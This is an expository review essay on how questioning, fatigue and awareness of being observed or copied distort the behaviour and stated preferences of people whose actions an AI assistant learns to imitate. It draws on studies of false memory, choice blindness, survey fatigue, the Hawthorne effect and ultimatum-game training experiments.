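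*Slip Through the Chat*, a follow-up from the same group (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), tested 180 people who had read a news-style article. Some then read a summary of it and others discussed it with a chatbot, and in each case the information was either honest or slightly false. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that people who talked to the misleading chatbot remembered the most false points and the fewest true ones, and were less confident in their memories than the other groups that had read a summary or used a chatbot. The study tested memory only straight afterwards, and only for material of no personal importance to the participants.

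A chatbot that avoids leading questions can improve a witness's later recall. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), 90 people witnessed a mock event. Ten minutes later, a third answered brief, straightforward questions from a chatbot, a third answered them in person, and a third answered none. In a full interview a week later, the chatbot group correctly recalled 57 of 111 details on average, compared with 52 for the in-person group and 38 for those with no early questions. The chatbot group did not make clearly more errors. In *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children*, children also recalled a mock event more accurately after a friendly opening conversation written by a language model.

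Even these good interviews changed people, since those who had answered early questions knew more about the event a week later than they otherwise would have. This is useful in a witness, but it can complicate imitation, because a demonstrator who has just described her past decisions in detail may remember them better, and perhaps rely on them more, than she would have without being questioned.

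The bigger danger is that the assistant's question contains a false premise about the editor's past. Suppose it asks, "When you refused Anna's extension in March, what made you decide?" but the editor had granted it. If she doesn't check, she may explain a refusal that never happened, and the assistant would learn a reason for being strict from its own mistake.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

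In a memory experiment, researchers can tell when an answer is false because they know what happened, but they have no such record to check a stated preference against. Psychologists who study decisions have argued since the 1970s that people often have no ready preference and construct one when asked.

Early evidence came from Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic's experiments on gambles. Suppose one gamble offers a 90% chance of winning $10 and another a 10% chance of winning $90. Both are worth $9 on average. Many people choose the safer gamble but set a higher selling price on the riskier one. Choosing seems to draw attention to the chance of winning, and pricing to the size of the prize. An imitator would therefore draw opposite conclusions about which gamble such a person prefers, depending on whether it asked only for choices or only for prices.

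In 1991, Baruch Fischhoff described a range of views about people's values. At one end, people have a settled value for every question, which researchers can find by asking properly. At the other, people have only a few basic values and must work out everything else on the spot, and the question partly determines which considerations they use. James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne argued in 1998 that consumers, similarly, often build their preferences while choosing, and do so differently depending on the task.

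In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed that an arbitrary starting point can change how much people say they would pay. They asked 55 business students to write the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, then say whether they would pay that much for each of several products. The students then stated the most they would pay for each. For a cordless keyboard, the average was about $16 among the fifth of students with the lowest digits and about $56 among the fifth with the highest.

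The students still generally offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, whatever their digits. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness", in which the first number can be accidental but later answers are sensible relative to it. This makes consistency, a common check on imitators, less reliable, because a person who repeats or extends her earlier answers will look consistent even if the first answer came from the probe.

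Researchers disagree about the size of the effect. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure with ordinary consumer goods in 2012 and found only very weak anchoring. A random number may have little influence on the price people put on something they buy regularly. The editor's assistant is more likely to supply a number that looks relevant, for example by asking "Would you offer this author an advance of £20,000?" before asking the editor how much she would offer.

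### Explaining a choice one did not make

People can also accept a preference that someone else attributes to them. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they often gave reasons for the choice they had not made, sometimes mentioning features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

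Misleading people about what they chose can affect their later choices. In a 2014 study, Johansson, Hall and colleagues let people choose again between the same pairs of faces. After an unnoticed switch, people were more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected. In 2018, Thomas Strandberg, working with Hall and Johansson, used a similar trick to reverse some of people's answers on political issues. Participants corrected about half of the reversals. A week later, their opinions had still moved towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among people whom the researchers had asked to argue for those answers.

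Strandberg's result suggests that asking someone to explain an answer they never gave can strengthen that answer. An assistant could do this by accident if it misread one of the editor's replies, summarised her policy wrongly, and asked her to explain that summary.

### Are preferences found or made?

Some researchers think the constructed view goes too far. Itamar Simonson, whose experiments had helped to establish it, argued in 2008 that people also have inherent preferences that stay hidden until the right experience reveals them. Someone who tastes a new food and loves it has learned something about herself, and a waiter who asks whether she likes it doesn't create that preference. The economist Charles Plott similarly proposed that practice and feedback in markets help people discover what they want and make fewer mistakes over time.

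Everyday life supports the milder view. The wording of a question will not make the editor start to enjoy rude letters, and her archive may show that she treated late authors the same way for ten years without being asked about it. Such a record is more convincing than consistent answers to a questionnaire, because people can repeat an answer they first worked out when they were asked.

The two views disagree most about unfamiliar cases. If the editor has a preference she hasn't discovered, different fair ways of helping her think should lead her to roughly the same answer. If the question helps create the preference, her answer may depend on which way of helping her is used. The evidence on choice blindness and anchors shows that this can happen, but not how often it does for decisions people care about and know well.

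### COPREF

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that developers of language-model assistants usually assume a user can answer any question about what she wants. In the paper's example, a new hiker asks for boots without knowing that the depth of the grooves in the sole affects where she can safely walk. Asking her about groove depth is useless until someone explains why it matters.

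Their model, COPREF (short for Co-constructed Preferences), divides the features of a product according to what a person needs before she can state a preference:

- For a search feature, such as price, a plain question is enough.
- For an experience feature, such as a style of neckline, she needs to see examples.
- For a credence feature, such as one type of fabric over another, she needs a technical explanation.

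The same feature can fall under different headings for different people. The editor could probably say at once how long a novel should be, but she might need to see several covers before choosing one and might need a lawyer to explain a clause about film rights.

Saracay and colleagues tested the idea with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. Each answered questions about ten features, and could ask for examples or an explanation instead of answering. Every participant asked for one or the other at least once. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

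This is good evidence that a plain question often fails, but weaker evidence about what the examples and explanations did, because the researchers counted any written preference as a success. Some participants may have named a neckline only because they had just seen it and the researchers had asked again. The researchers did not ask any group the same question twice without help, and they did not check whether people still held their new preferences later.

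The model assumes that the conversation can't invent preferences. Each simulated user has a target item, x*, from the start, and her preferred value for any feature f is the target's value, φ_f(x*). At first she is aware of only a few of these preferences. The assistant's questions, examples and explanations can add to the set she is aware of, S, but they can't change the values, and she never forgets or revises one. Despite its name, COPREF describes a user discovering preferences she already had. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may be less stable.

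Even with such cooperative users, assistants did poorly in a shopping test. The assistant talked to a simulated user for up to five turns and recommended five items, from which the user picked one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had all the user's preferences in advance, but users ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time after a conversation. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% for clothes, films or books. Often the assistant had not helped the user learn enough to recognise the right item.

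If an AI system asks a demonstrator only plain questions, it may get no answer or a hasty one. If it offers examples and explanations, it gets fuller answers, but the person forms them from material the system chose.

### What does accurate imitation mean when there was no answer?

Suppose an editor has never had an author ask to withdraw a book a week before printing. She has no policy for the assistant to discover, but there may still be a fact about how she would respond, just as there can be a fact about how someone would react to a joke they haven't heard. An accurate imitator would respond the same way she would.

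However, her reaction may depend on how the request is worded. Suppose she would agree 70% of the time if the message began with the author's distress and 40% of the time if it began with the printer's bill, though the facts were the same. If three quarters of real requests would begin with the author's distress and the rest with the bill, she would agree to 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 40% = 62.5% of them overall. An assistant that tests her only with messages that begin with the bill will estimate 40%, which is 22.5 points too low. Her answer to each wording is true, and the error comes from the assistant treating her answer to one wording as her answer to all of them.

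An imitator can be accurate even if the person has no settled preference, provided it learns how her response varies with the situation. A realistic message is therefore a better probe than the assistant's summary, because it gives her the same material as the real situation would. But answering even a realistic invented request gives the editor a precedent, which she may follow when the first real request arrives.

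A designer might instead aim for the answer she would reach after careful thought. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that this standard also depends on the person, because people have preferences about which preferences to have and how they form them. The editor might welcome a clear explanation of how a late withdrawal harms everyone involved, but object to a question that planted a figure in her mind, even if both led her to the same decision. Franklin and colleagues discuss the view that influence is manipulative when it bypasses a person's capacity for reflective choice. By that test, how the assistant helped her reach an answer matters as well as the answer itself.

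Careful thought may not settle the matter either. If the editor would refuse after hearing from the printer first but agree after hearing from the author first, and would stand by either decision, no single prediction is correct. Scoring the imitator on her later behaviour would hide this and might give it a reason to shape her answers. Until she decides, an assistant that reports both possible decisions describes her more accurately than one that picks the likelier.

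## What happens when a person is asked too much?

A person with a clear opinion may still not make the effort to answer a fair question well. Survey researchers call this satisficing, which means giving an answer just good enough to move on. Herbert Simon introduced the idea in 1956 in his work on decision-making, and Jon Krosnick set out a full theory of it for surveys in 1991.

*Satisficing in Surveys* (Roberts and colleagues, 2019) explains the theory of satisficing and reviews the research on it. A careful answer takes four steps: understanding the question, searching memory, forming a judgement and choosing a response. In weak satisficing, people hurry through all four steps and may pick the first acceptable option or agree with whatever statement they are given. In strong satisficing, they skip steps and may give every item the same rating, say "don't know" or pick an answer at random.

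Krosnick proposed that satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder, and less likely as the person's ability and motivation rise:

p(satisficing) = a₁ × difficulty / (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

The a's are constants. If difficulty doubles while motivation halves, the formula makes satisficing four times as likely.

The evidence supports the three factors better than it supports the formula. Of the 141 articles in the review, 78 looked at difficulty, and 74% of those found that it affected answer quality. The figures for motivation and ability were 68% and 61%. But some effects contradicted the theory, and only half of the studies that examined more than one factor reported that the factors strengthened or weakened each other's effects, as would be expected if they multiply.

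### Tired, bored or taking a short cut

An editor who answers "no" to her assistant's sixtieth question may be tired and unable to concentrate, or bored and unwilling to. Or she may have noticed that "yes" leads to three more questions about the length and terms of the extension, while "no" leads straight to the next message.

An adaptive assistant can teach her a subtler shortcut. If it asks for her reasons only when her answer differs from its prediction, she can finish sooner by giving the answer it expects. Her answers would then become easier to predict, even if she still handled her real mail the same way.

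### Moving a question to later in the survey

In *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) studied survey fatigue by changing when people reached the same question. Comparing early and late answers in an ordinary survey reveals little about fatigue, because the questions are different. They interviewed about 5,600 people in rural Liberia and Malawi, most of them twice, in sessions that lasted around two and a half hours. Every interview began with the same sections, followed by three blocks of questions in one of six orders, chosen at random. This moved a given section by up to about 30 minutes.

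| What people reported | Change for each extra hour before the question |
|---|---|
| Number of transfers given to others | −64% |
| Number of purchases on credit | −26% |
| Setbacks the household had suffered | −19% |
| Kinds of food bought | −12% |
| Total spending on food | −25% |
| Durable goods owned | no clear change |
| Loans | no clear change |

Interviewers used open questions for transfers and credit purchases, and read out a list for setbacks, food, durable goods and loans. Lists may help tired people remember, but Jeong and colleagues did not randomise the format, so the topics could explain the difference. The hourly figures are also scaled up from much smaller delays. A real delay of half an hour would reduce the number of kinds of food reported by about 6%.

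Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Are we done yet?*, Ambler, Herskowitz and Maredia (2021) asked people in rural Ghana about the work of each member of their household, in random order. Moving someone one place later in the order reduced the number of activities reported for that person by 2.2%. In an Ethiopian telephone survey by Abay and colleagues, asking about diet 15 minutes later reduced the variety of foods people reported by 8–17%. But when Laajaj and Macours randomised the order of skills tests and questions for farmers in Kenya, they found no effect of time.

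Jeong and colleagues also looked for signs of which process was at work. They had been surveying some of the same people by telephone every two months, for 30 to 40 minutes each time, and began to randomise the order of the questions only after each person had completed several rounds. By then, these people had had plenty of time to learn that answering "no" avoids follow-up questions. If that knowledge alone explained the missing answers, they should have skipped items equally often at the start and end of a call. Instead, they reported roughly 8% fewer kinds of food when the question came ten minutes later, though most of the other telephone results were unclear.

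This suggests that mental effort matters, but it doesn't rule out the shortcut, because a tired person may be more willing to use a trick she already knows. In the long interviews, fatigue seemed to affect both memorable and forgettable items, which fits deliberate skipping better than failing memory. Jeong and colleagues conclude that both may play a part, and note that the interviewers could have been tired too, a problem that a software interviewer would avoid.

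### When people keep choosing

In a choice experiment, people repeatedly pick between options that differ in a few features, such as the price and length of a train journey. Many systems that learn preferences ask for the same kind of comparison. In 1994, Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly found that choices became more random as one such survey went on. In *Not Bored Yet* (2012), Stephane Hess, David Hensher and Daly examined several newer surveys and found no clear increase in randomness in any of them.

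People can also get better at the task. In *The First Time Is the Hardest* (2012), Fredrik Carlsson, Morten Mørkbak and Søren Olsen gave people sixteen choices between chicken products, the last eight identical to the first eight. Their results suggest that people were still learning how to choose during the early questions. Discarding a demonstrator's later answers could therefore remove some of her best ones.

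A dozen or so short comparisons are far less tiring than two hours of recalling household spending, so these results are compatible with those from Liberia and Malawi. If an assistant asks the editor ten quick questions, fatigue probably won't affect the answers much. The interviews and questionnaires used to build some digital twins took two hours or more in total, which makes them closer to the long surveys.

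### Demonstrators who have to correct a machine

Labelling situations that the imitator reached by itself, as DAgger requires, can be hard even for someone who isn't tired. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), ten students taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then another 40. Separately, each student watched half-speed videos of 40 of the robot's own attempts and used a mouse to mark what it should have done at each moment.

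Robots trained entirely on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for those trained partly on the corrections. Half the students did the corrections first and half did them second, so tiredness over the two-hour session is unlikely to explain the difference. Laskey and colleagues suggest it arose because the robot's mistakes led it into positions that needed more complicated movements, and because the students had to judge each correction without seeing what it would do.

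To test the second explanation, they asked five of the students to control the robot and then to reproduce their own movements through the labelling screen. The correlation between the original and reproduced movements was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for moving the arm in and out, where 1 would be a perfect match. The samples were small, but the result matters for imitation because a label can differ from what the demonstrator would do even when she is trying to report exactly that. The editor may have the same trouble if her assistant shows her a correspondence it has already mishandled and asks what she would have written three messages ago.

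People also differ in the errors they make. Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, in *MIND MELD*, asked people to correct a simulated car with a steering wheel while they watched it drive. Some habitually turned the wheel too far or not far enough, and some reacted late or early. The researchers had everyone correct a set of recorded drives for which a planning program had worked out the ideal steering. They used 76 people's corrections to train a network to summarise a person's habits and adjust that person's corrections accordingly.

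For 42 new participants, the adjustment improved the labels by 37.6%. Cars trained on adjusted labels reached their goal 2.1 times as often as cars trained with ordinary DAgger. But the method moves labels towards ideal driving. An imitator of one particular driver should keep the habits she shows when driving and remove only those that labelling introduces. No program can supply an ideal letter, so for the editor, designers would have to compare her labels with her real replies.

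Schrum and colleagues also assume that a person's correcting style stays constant, and they expect that assumption to fail over longer periods. Fatigue could make it fail within a single session. A driver who reacts half a second late at the start and a full second late by the end would need a different adjustment at each point.

### The cost of interruptions

A demonstrator with other work to do also has to stop it, take in the new situation and later pick up where she left off. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure the burden on a person who supervises a robot as

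B = L × C + D

Here C is the number of switches between human and robot control, L is the time each switch takes, and D is the number of actions the person performs, each lasting one unit of time. If she takes over ten times for two actions each, she makes 20 switches and the burden is 20L + 20. If she takes over twice for ten actions each, she makes 4 switches and the burden is 4L + 20. She performs 20 actions either way, but when a switch takes as long as five actions, the burden is 120 in the first case and 40 in the second.

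LazyDAgger reduces switching between the robot and its human supervisor by making the condition for returning control to the robot stricter. The robot hands over control when it predicts that its action would differ too much from the supervisor's. It takes control back only when the action it would choose is much closer to the one she is taking. On three simulated tasks, this reduced switches by an average of 60% compared with an earlier method, SafeDAgger, with no loss of performance. Switches also fell by 60% on a physical robot that handled fabric.

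The supervisor in those three simulated tasks was a program, so the results are evidence of fewer interruptions but not of less fatigue. The formula also treats the hundredth action as no more burdensome than the first. Even so, longer turns also let a human demonstrator see the effects of her actions instead of labelling isolated moments. The editor might similarly answer ten messages together at the end of the day. That would spare her nine interruptions, but she would see related messages side by side, and one could influence her answer to the next.

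### Annotators who work for weeks

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. The students' agreement fell from 92 in the first batch of tweets to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from random labelling.

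They also more often gave the same label several times in a row. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. This may mean they had stopped considering each tweet separately, but the evidence is weak, because the same mix of labels in random order would give runs of about 1.6, and a batch with more tweets of one kind would give longer runs.

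The students worked faster as time went on, but they had spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on. The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet. Agreement was 98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, and 65 when more than a day separated the first and last labels. The later batches took longer to complete and fell near the end of the semester, so the effects of tiredness, exams and gradual changes in the students' standards are hard to separate. The labels deteriorated, but the cause can't be established from a study of three people with no randomisation.

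Some researchers want active learning systems to take fatigue into account. In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) tested a program that chooses who should label each item based partly on annotators' mood and tiredness, and found that it reduced labelling errors. However, Mortágua simulated the annotators and assumed the size of the fatigue effect. A system learning to imitate one person has nobody else to ask, so it could choose only when to ask her.

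### How fatigue misleads an imitator

Suppose the assistant is again trying to find out whether the editor is lenient or strict. When she was rested, her answer about a second extension provided 0.53 bits of information. If she is so tired that she answers at random half the time, she says "yes" with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9 if she is lenient, and 0.3 instead of 0.1 if she is strict. Her answer then provides only 0.12 bits, so the assistant needs more than four answers to learn as much as it would have learned from one when she was rested.

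An assistant that keeps asking until it is confident will therefore ask a tired person more questions, which will tire her further. Methods that query wherever several versions of the imitator disagree have the same weakness, since random answers can make the versions disagree more. These methods also tend to pick the cases she finds hardest. In Krosnick's formula, such a system raises difficulty and lowers motivation. The surveys and labelling studies did not test this loop directly, but each step is plausible.

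Uniform answers cause the opposite problem. If the editor is bored and types "no" three times, an assistant that takes the answers at face value multiplies the odds that she is strict by nine each time, going from even odds to 729 to 1, or 99.9% certainty. It then has no reason to ask again, so the questioning ends and the mistake remains. Checking her answers for consistency would not reveal the problem, because they are all the same.

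An editor who really refuses every request would give the same answers, so the assistant needs other evidence, such as her sent mail, to tell the two apart. But its questions can distort that evidence too. If she is curt with authors because she has just answered sixty of the assistant's questions, her sent mail no longer shows how she would have written without them. Curtness at the end of a long working day is different, because it is part of how she normally handles her mail, and an accurate imitator would be curt then too.

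## Do people act differently when they know they are being watched or copied?

Even if an assistant never asks the editor anything, knowing that it reads her mail and will copy her may change what she writes. Passive observation avoids the effects of questions, but it avoids this effect only if she doesn't know she is being observed.

The Hawthorne effect is named after a factory near Chicago whose own records give little support to the claim, found in many textbooks, that workers there produced more simply because someone was studying them. Recent experiments found a clearer change in behavior when people were told that an AI system would learn from their choices, a situation closer to imitation.

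### What happened at the Hawthorne works

The first experiments at Western Electric's Hawthorne works, a telephone equipment factory, ran from 1924 to 1927 and tested whether better lighting made workers more productive. *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (Levitt and List, 2009) describes how engineers varied the artificial light in three departments where women assembled relays (a type of telephone switch) and wound coils of wire. In the last phase, the engineers blacked out the windows of one room and lowered the light in steps from 11.5 foot-candles to 1.4, compared with 4 under the factory's original lighting.

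The longest experiment began in April 1927 with five women who assembled relays. According to *The Hawthorne defect*, the researchers secretly recorded the women's output for two weeks, then moved them to a separate test room. Over the next five years they changed the women's rest breaks, working hours, seating and pay. *Was There a Hawthorne Effect?* (Jones, 1992) counts 24 experimental periods over 270 weeks.

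The psychologist John French introduced the term "Hawthorne effect" in a 1953 textbook chapter, attributing the women's higher output to their special social position and treatment. When the researchers took away the rest breaks in the twelfth period, the group's output fell to about 4% below its trend. Later textbooks wrongly claimed that output rose whatever the researchers did, even when they made conditions worse.

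Output in the test room did rise over the years, but there were other reasons for the increase. From the eighth week, the women's pay depended on their own group's output instead of the plant average. In early 1928 the researchers also replaced two of the five women. The two who left had averaged about 52 relays an hour, while their replacements averaged about 70 and 73 over the following years.

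*The Hawthorne Experiments* (Franke and Kaul, 1978) was the first published statistical analysis of the test room. It found that the recorded experimental variables accounted for about 90% of the variation. Jones looked for a rise in output whenever the researchers changed something. He compared each woman's output in the week before a change with her output in the week of the change and the weeks after, adjusting for factors such as illness, rest time, faulty materials and the weather. He found no consistent rise. After major changes, the output of the five main workers dipped slightly in the first week, in one case from 70.3 relays an hour to 69.6.

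Most researchers believed the data from the lighting experiments had been lost until Levitt and List found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. The engineers had made every lighting change on a Monday. Output rose sharply on those days, but it rose just as sharply on Mondays when they changed nothing, because it was always very low on Saturdays.

Levitt and List did find hints of a subtler effect. Output was 3–4% higher while experiments were under way than before they began, but this difference disappeared when they compared only days in the same room, month and year. Output also responded slightly more to artificial light, which the workers knew the engineers controlled, than to daylight, but a typical change in artificial light raised output by less than 1%.

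These reanalyses don't prove that being studied had no effect on the women. As Jones points out, the whole five years in the test room could count as a single treatment, and the researchers had no comparison group. The records can't show how much the women would have produced if no one had been studying them.

### Evidence from schools and hospitals

Education researchers took the textbook account of the Hawthorne effect seriously and added special comparison groups to their experiments. Pupils in these groups got extra attention, a substitute activity or the news that they were in an experiment, but not the teaching method being tested. *Hawthorne Control Procedures in Educational Experiments* (Adair, Sharpe and Huynh, 1989) identified 86 such studies. In the 38 comparisons that could be combined, the special groups did better than untreated pupils by only 0.01 standard deviations (margin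 of error −0.07 to 0.08), while the teaching methods had an average effect of 0.20. About half of the 86 studies involved children, who may be less susceptible to the Hawthorne effect than adults.

The evidence from health research is more mixed. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies designed to measure the effect, all but one from the health sciences. Twelve found a statistically significant effect of some kind, five clearly found none, and two were too small to be conclusive.

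The reviewers combined results as odds ratios. The odds of a behaviour are the chance that a person does it divided by the chance that they don't, and an odds ratio of 1 means no effect. The last column below shows how many people would do something while being studied if half would do it when not being studied.

| Studies combined | Odds ratio | Share who would do it if studied |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 with a yes-or-no outcome | 1.17 | 54% |
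| Five randomised trials | 1.06 | 51% |
| Six studies of answering questions about oneself | 1.07 | 52% |
| Eight studies of being observed or aware of being studied | 1.21 | 55% |

Being observed seems to affect behavior more than answering questions does, but the comparison is rough because the observation studies included more of the weaker designs. Results also varied so widely that McCambridge and colleagues urge caution about all the averages. Only two studies found an effect lasting more than six months. Both questioned people repeatedly and relied on self-reports, so part of the lasting change may have been in what people reported rather than what they did. In primary-care research since 2012, the estimated effect also depended on study quality. The combined odds ratio was about 1.8 in weaker studies and 1.04 in better ones, and the lower figure is compatible with no effect.

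The effect can still be large when an observer is present and people know what the observer is checking. In 2014 Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues reported on a Canadian hospital where electronic tags tracked hand-hygiene auditors and sensors counted each use of the soap and hand-rub dispensers. Dispensers within sight of an auditor got about three times as much use as when no auditor was visible. The auditors could not have learned this from their own notes, because they recorded only what people did in front of them. An imitator trained on those notes would have copied staff who were cleaning their hands far more often than usual.

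### Several effects under one name

The results disagree partly because researchers use "Hawthorne effect" for several different processes. Adair and colleagues distinguish the special attention participants receive, their awareness of being in an experiment, and the novelty of what they are doing. McCambridge and colleagues describe a common explanation based on awareness, in which people work out what the researchers expect or approve of and conform to it. At Hawthorne, pay and supervision also changed, which could have affected output even if the women had not known that anyone was studying them.

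Reactions to novelty and to being watched have different consequences for an imitator. Suppose the editor answers authors faster during her assistant's first month. If she is responding to the novelty, the change will probably fade, and the assistant should give that month's mail less weight. If she thinks her publisher can read the assistant's logs, she may keep answering quickly for as long as the logging continues.

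Conforming to expectations can also change demonstrators' behavior in opposite directions. An editor who believes good editors are generous may grant more extensions when she feels watched, while one who believes they are firm may grant fewer.

### When people know that they are training an AI system

Being copied gives people another reason to change their behavior, because their choices help determine how a machine will act later. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool tested this in a series of experiments with the ultimatum game.

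In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player accepts, both receive their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about her own money in that round would accept any amount above zero. But according to *Cognitive process underlying ultimatum game*, most proposers offer 40–50% of the money, and people tend to reject offers below 30%. Rejecting an offer therefore shows that someone is willing to give up money to resist unfairness.

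Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, asked people recruited online to accept or reject 24 proposals for dividing $10. Half the proposals came from other people and half from an AI system, and they offered the participant between $1 and $6. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI system, which they would meet in a later session, and did not mention training to the other 103. Those who thought they were training the AI system rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) but no more of the fair ones.

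These participants may have acted in their own interest, since a fairer AI system would offer them more money later. So in a second experiment, the researchers told 127 people that they would face the AI system they had trained, and told another 107 people that only other participants would face it. A third group of 101 heard nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the third group, with no clear difference between the two. The training groups also rejected slightly more of the fair offers, mainly those of $4.

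The differences were fairly large by the standards of measurement reactivity. Judging from the published test statistics, people who thought they were training an AI system rejected more unfair offers, by roughly 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.6 to 0.7 in the second. In Miles and colleagues' review, the average effect of asking about health behaviour was 0.06. But those studies often measured behaviour months later, while these experiments measured choices made during a six-minute game.

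Participants also sacrificed very little money. Their bonus was 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen. With 24 rounds, the rejection cost less than one cent on average. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, so participants might not try to train a fair machine if doing so cost them a serious amount of money.

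The design also leaves some doubt about the cause. On every round, people in the training groups saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that an AI system would learn from the offer, while the other group saw neither. Some of the difference could therefore come from feeling watched rather than from wanting to teach. This might also explain why it made no difference who would meet the AI system, since both training groups saw the webcam.

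### A change that outlasts the training

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five experiments with the same game. Again, people who knew they were training an AI system gave up money to reject unfair offers, whether or not they could benefit from the training. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis.

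The researchers then invited participants to play again, telling them that no AI system would learn from their choices this time. People who had trained one before continued to reject unfair offers more often. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit, but people may instead have remembered how they had played and wanted to be consistent. The result for an imitator is similar either way, because the demonstrator's behaviour has changed even when nothing is copying her.

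This makes it hard to find out what the unprobed person is like. A designer might train an assistant for a month, switch it off, and treat the editor's next month of mail as her normal behaviour. But if her habits changed during training, that mail will match the training data and appear to confirm it. Mail from before she knew about the assistant would be a better guide, though still an imperfect one.

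### Do people do it on purpose?

If the editor is consciously teaching her assistant, she could explain what she is doing and perhaps stop if asked. If she is reacting without much thought, she may not know that she has changed.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, investigated this in three more experiments by reversing the AI system's role. Participants again responded to offers, but some learned that their choices would train an AI system to respond to proposals that they or other people would make in a later session. A participant who would make the later proposals and wanted to earn as much as possible should now accept unfair offers, because she would receive money immediately and train a partner that let her keep most of the money next time.

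People rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues see this as a sign that people rely more on intuition than on deliberate calculation when they train AI systems. The result is evidence against careful planning for personal gain. But it doesn't show that people acted without thinking, because someone who had thought hard and decided that machines should not tolerate unfairness would also reject the offers.

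The participants' motives remain uncertain. The researchers had not asked people in the 2024 experiments why they chose as they did, and Kool told Washington University that the situation may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought about the future. All three papers come from the same team and use the same game, in which most people agree on what is fair. They are good evidence that knowing about the training can change people's choices, but we can't infer from them how much an editor would change her letters over several months of real work.

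How people think the system learns may matter too. Treiman and colleagues did not tell participants in the 2023 experiments what the AI system would do with their choices, so each had to guess. The researchers expect that people who were told would adapt, for example by punishing unfair offers more if the system aimed to maximise its own earnings. Similarly, an editor might become unusually careful if she believes her assistant will copy any single mistake, but carry on as usual if she believes it averages everything she writes.

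People can also adapt to a system's predictions if they see them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which 201 people chose between taking one box and taking two, five times in a row, and saw after each round what an AI system had predicted. The system never updated its predictions, but when it always predicted that people would take both boxes, its accuracy increased because people changed their behaviour to match. If the editor can see her assistant's guesses, a rise in its accuracy may mean that she has started to match them.

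### Acting as one wishes to be copied, and acting falsely

A person who changes her behaviour for an imitator is not necessarily deceiving it. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), a thesis about people assessed by AI systems, makes a related distinction. Someone who wants a better result may change "truthfully", by improving the qualities the system is meant to measure, or "fraudulently", by changing only how she appears. For example, a job applicant could learn a language or merely claim to speak it.

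The main question for an imitator is whether the demonstrator would want it to act on what she shows it. Suppose an editor normally sends a curt reply to 30 of every 100 rude letters. She isn't proud of this, so while an AI assistant is learning from her, she takes more care and is curt with only 10. These are real replies, and they show how she would like the assistant to write in her name.

Now suppose she thinks her publisher plans to replace her with the assistant. She might give it careless answers, or refuse extensions in writing and then grant them by phone. These responses show neither how she normally behaves nor how she wants the assistant to behave. A well-known case of deliberately bad training is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users taught it to produce racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within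 16 hours. Tay's users were mainly choosing what the machine would learn, rather than hiding their usual behaviour, so even sincere teaching can be harmful if the teachers have bad aims.

The better training data depends on what the imitator is for. If it should answer letters the way she wants, her careful replies are better, because a perfect copy of her usual behaviour would send 20 more curt replies per 100 rude letters than she wants. Her ordinary replies are better for predicting what she usually does, since an imitator trained on the careful ones would underestimate her usual rate of curt replies by 20 percentage points.

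Someone may want an AI system to copy behaviour that is less kind or less wise than her own. The editor may let favourite authors miss deadlines because she knows which of them will deliver in the end. If she doesn't trust the assistant to make that judgement, she might refuse everyone while it is learning. That would be a sensible rule for the assistant, but it wouldn't show how she usually treats authors. She might also exaggerate, as teachers do, by refusing even harmless requests to make the rule obvious. An assistant that treats these refusals as typical of her would become stricter than she wants.

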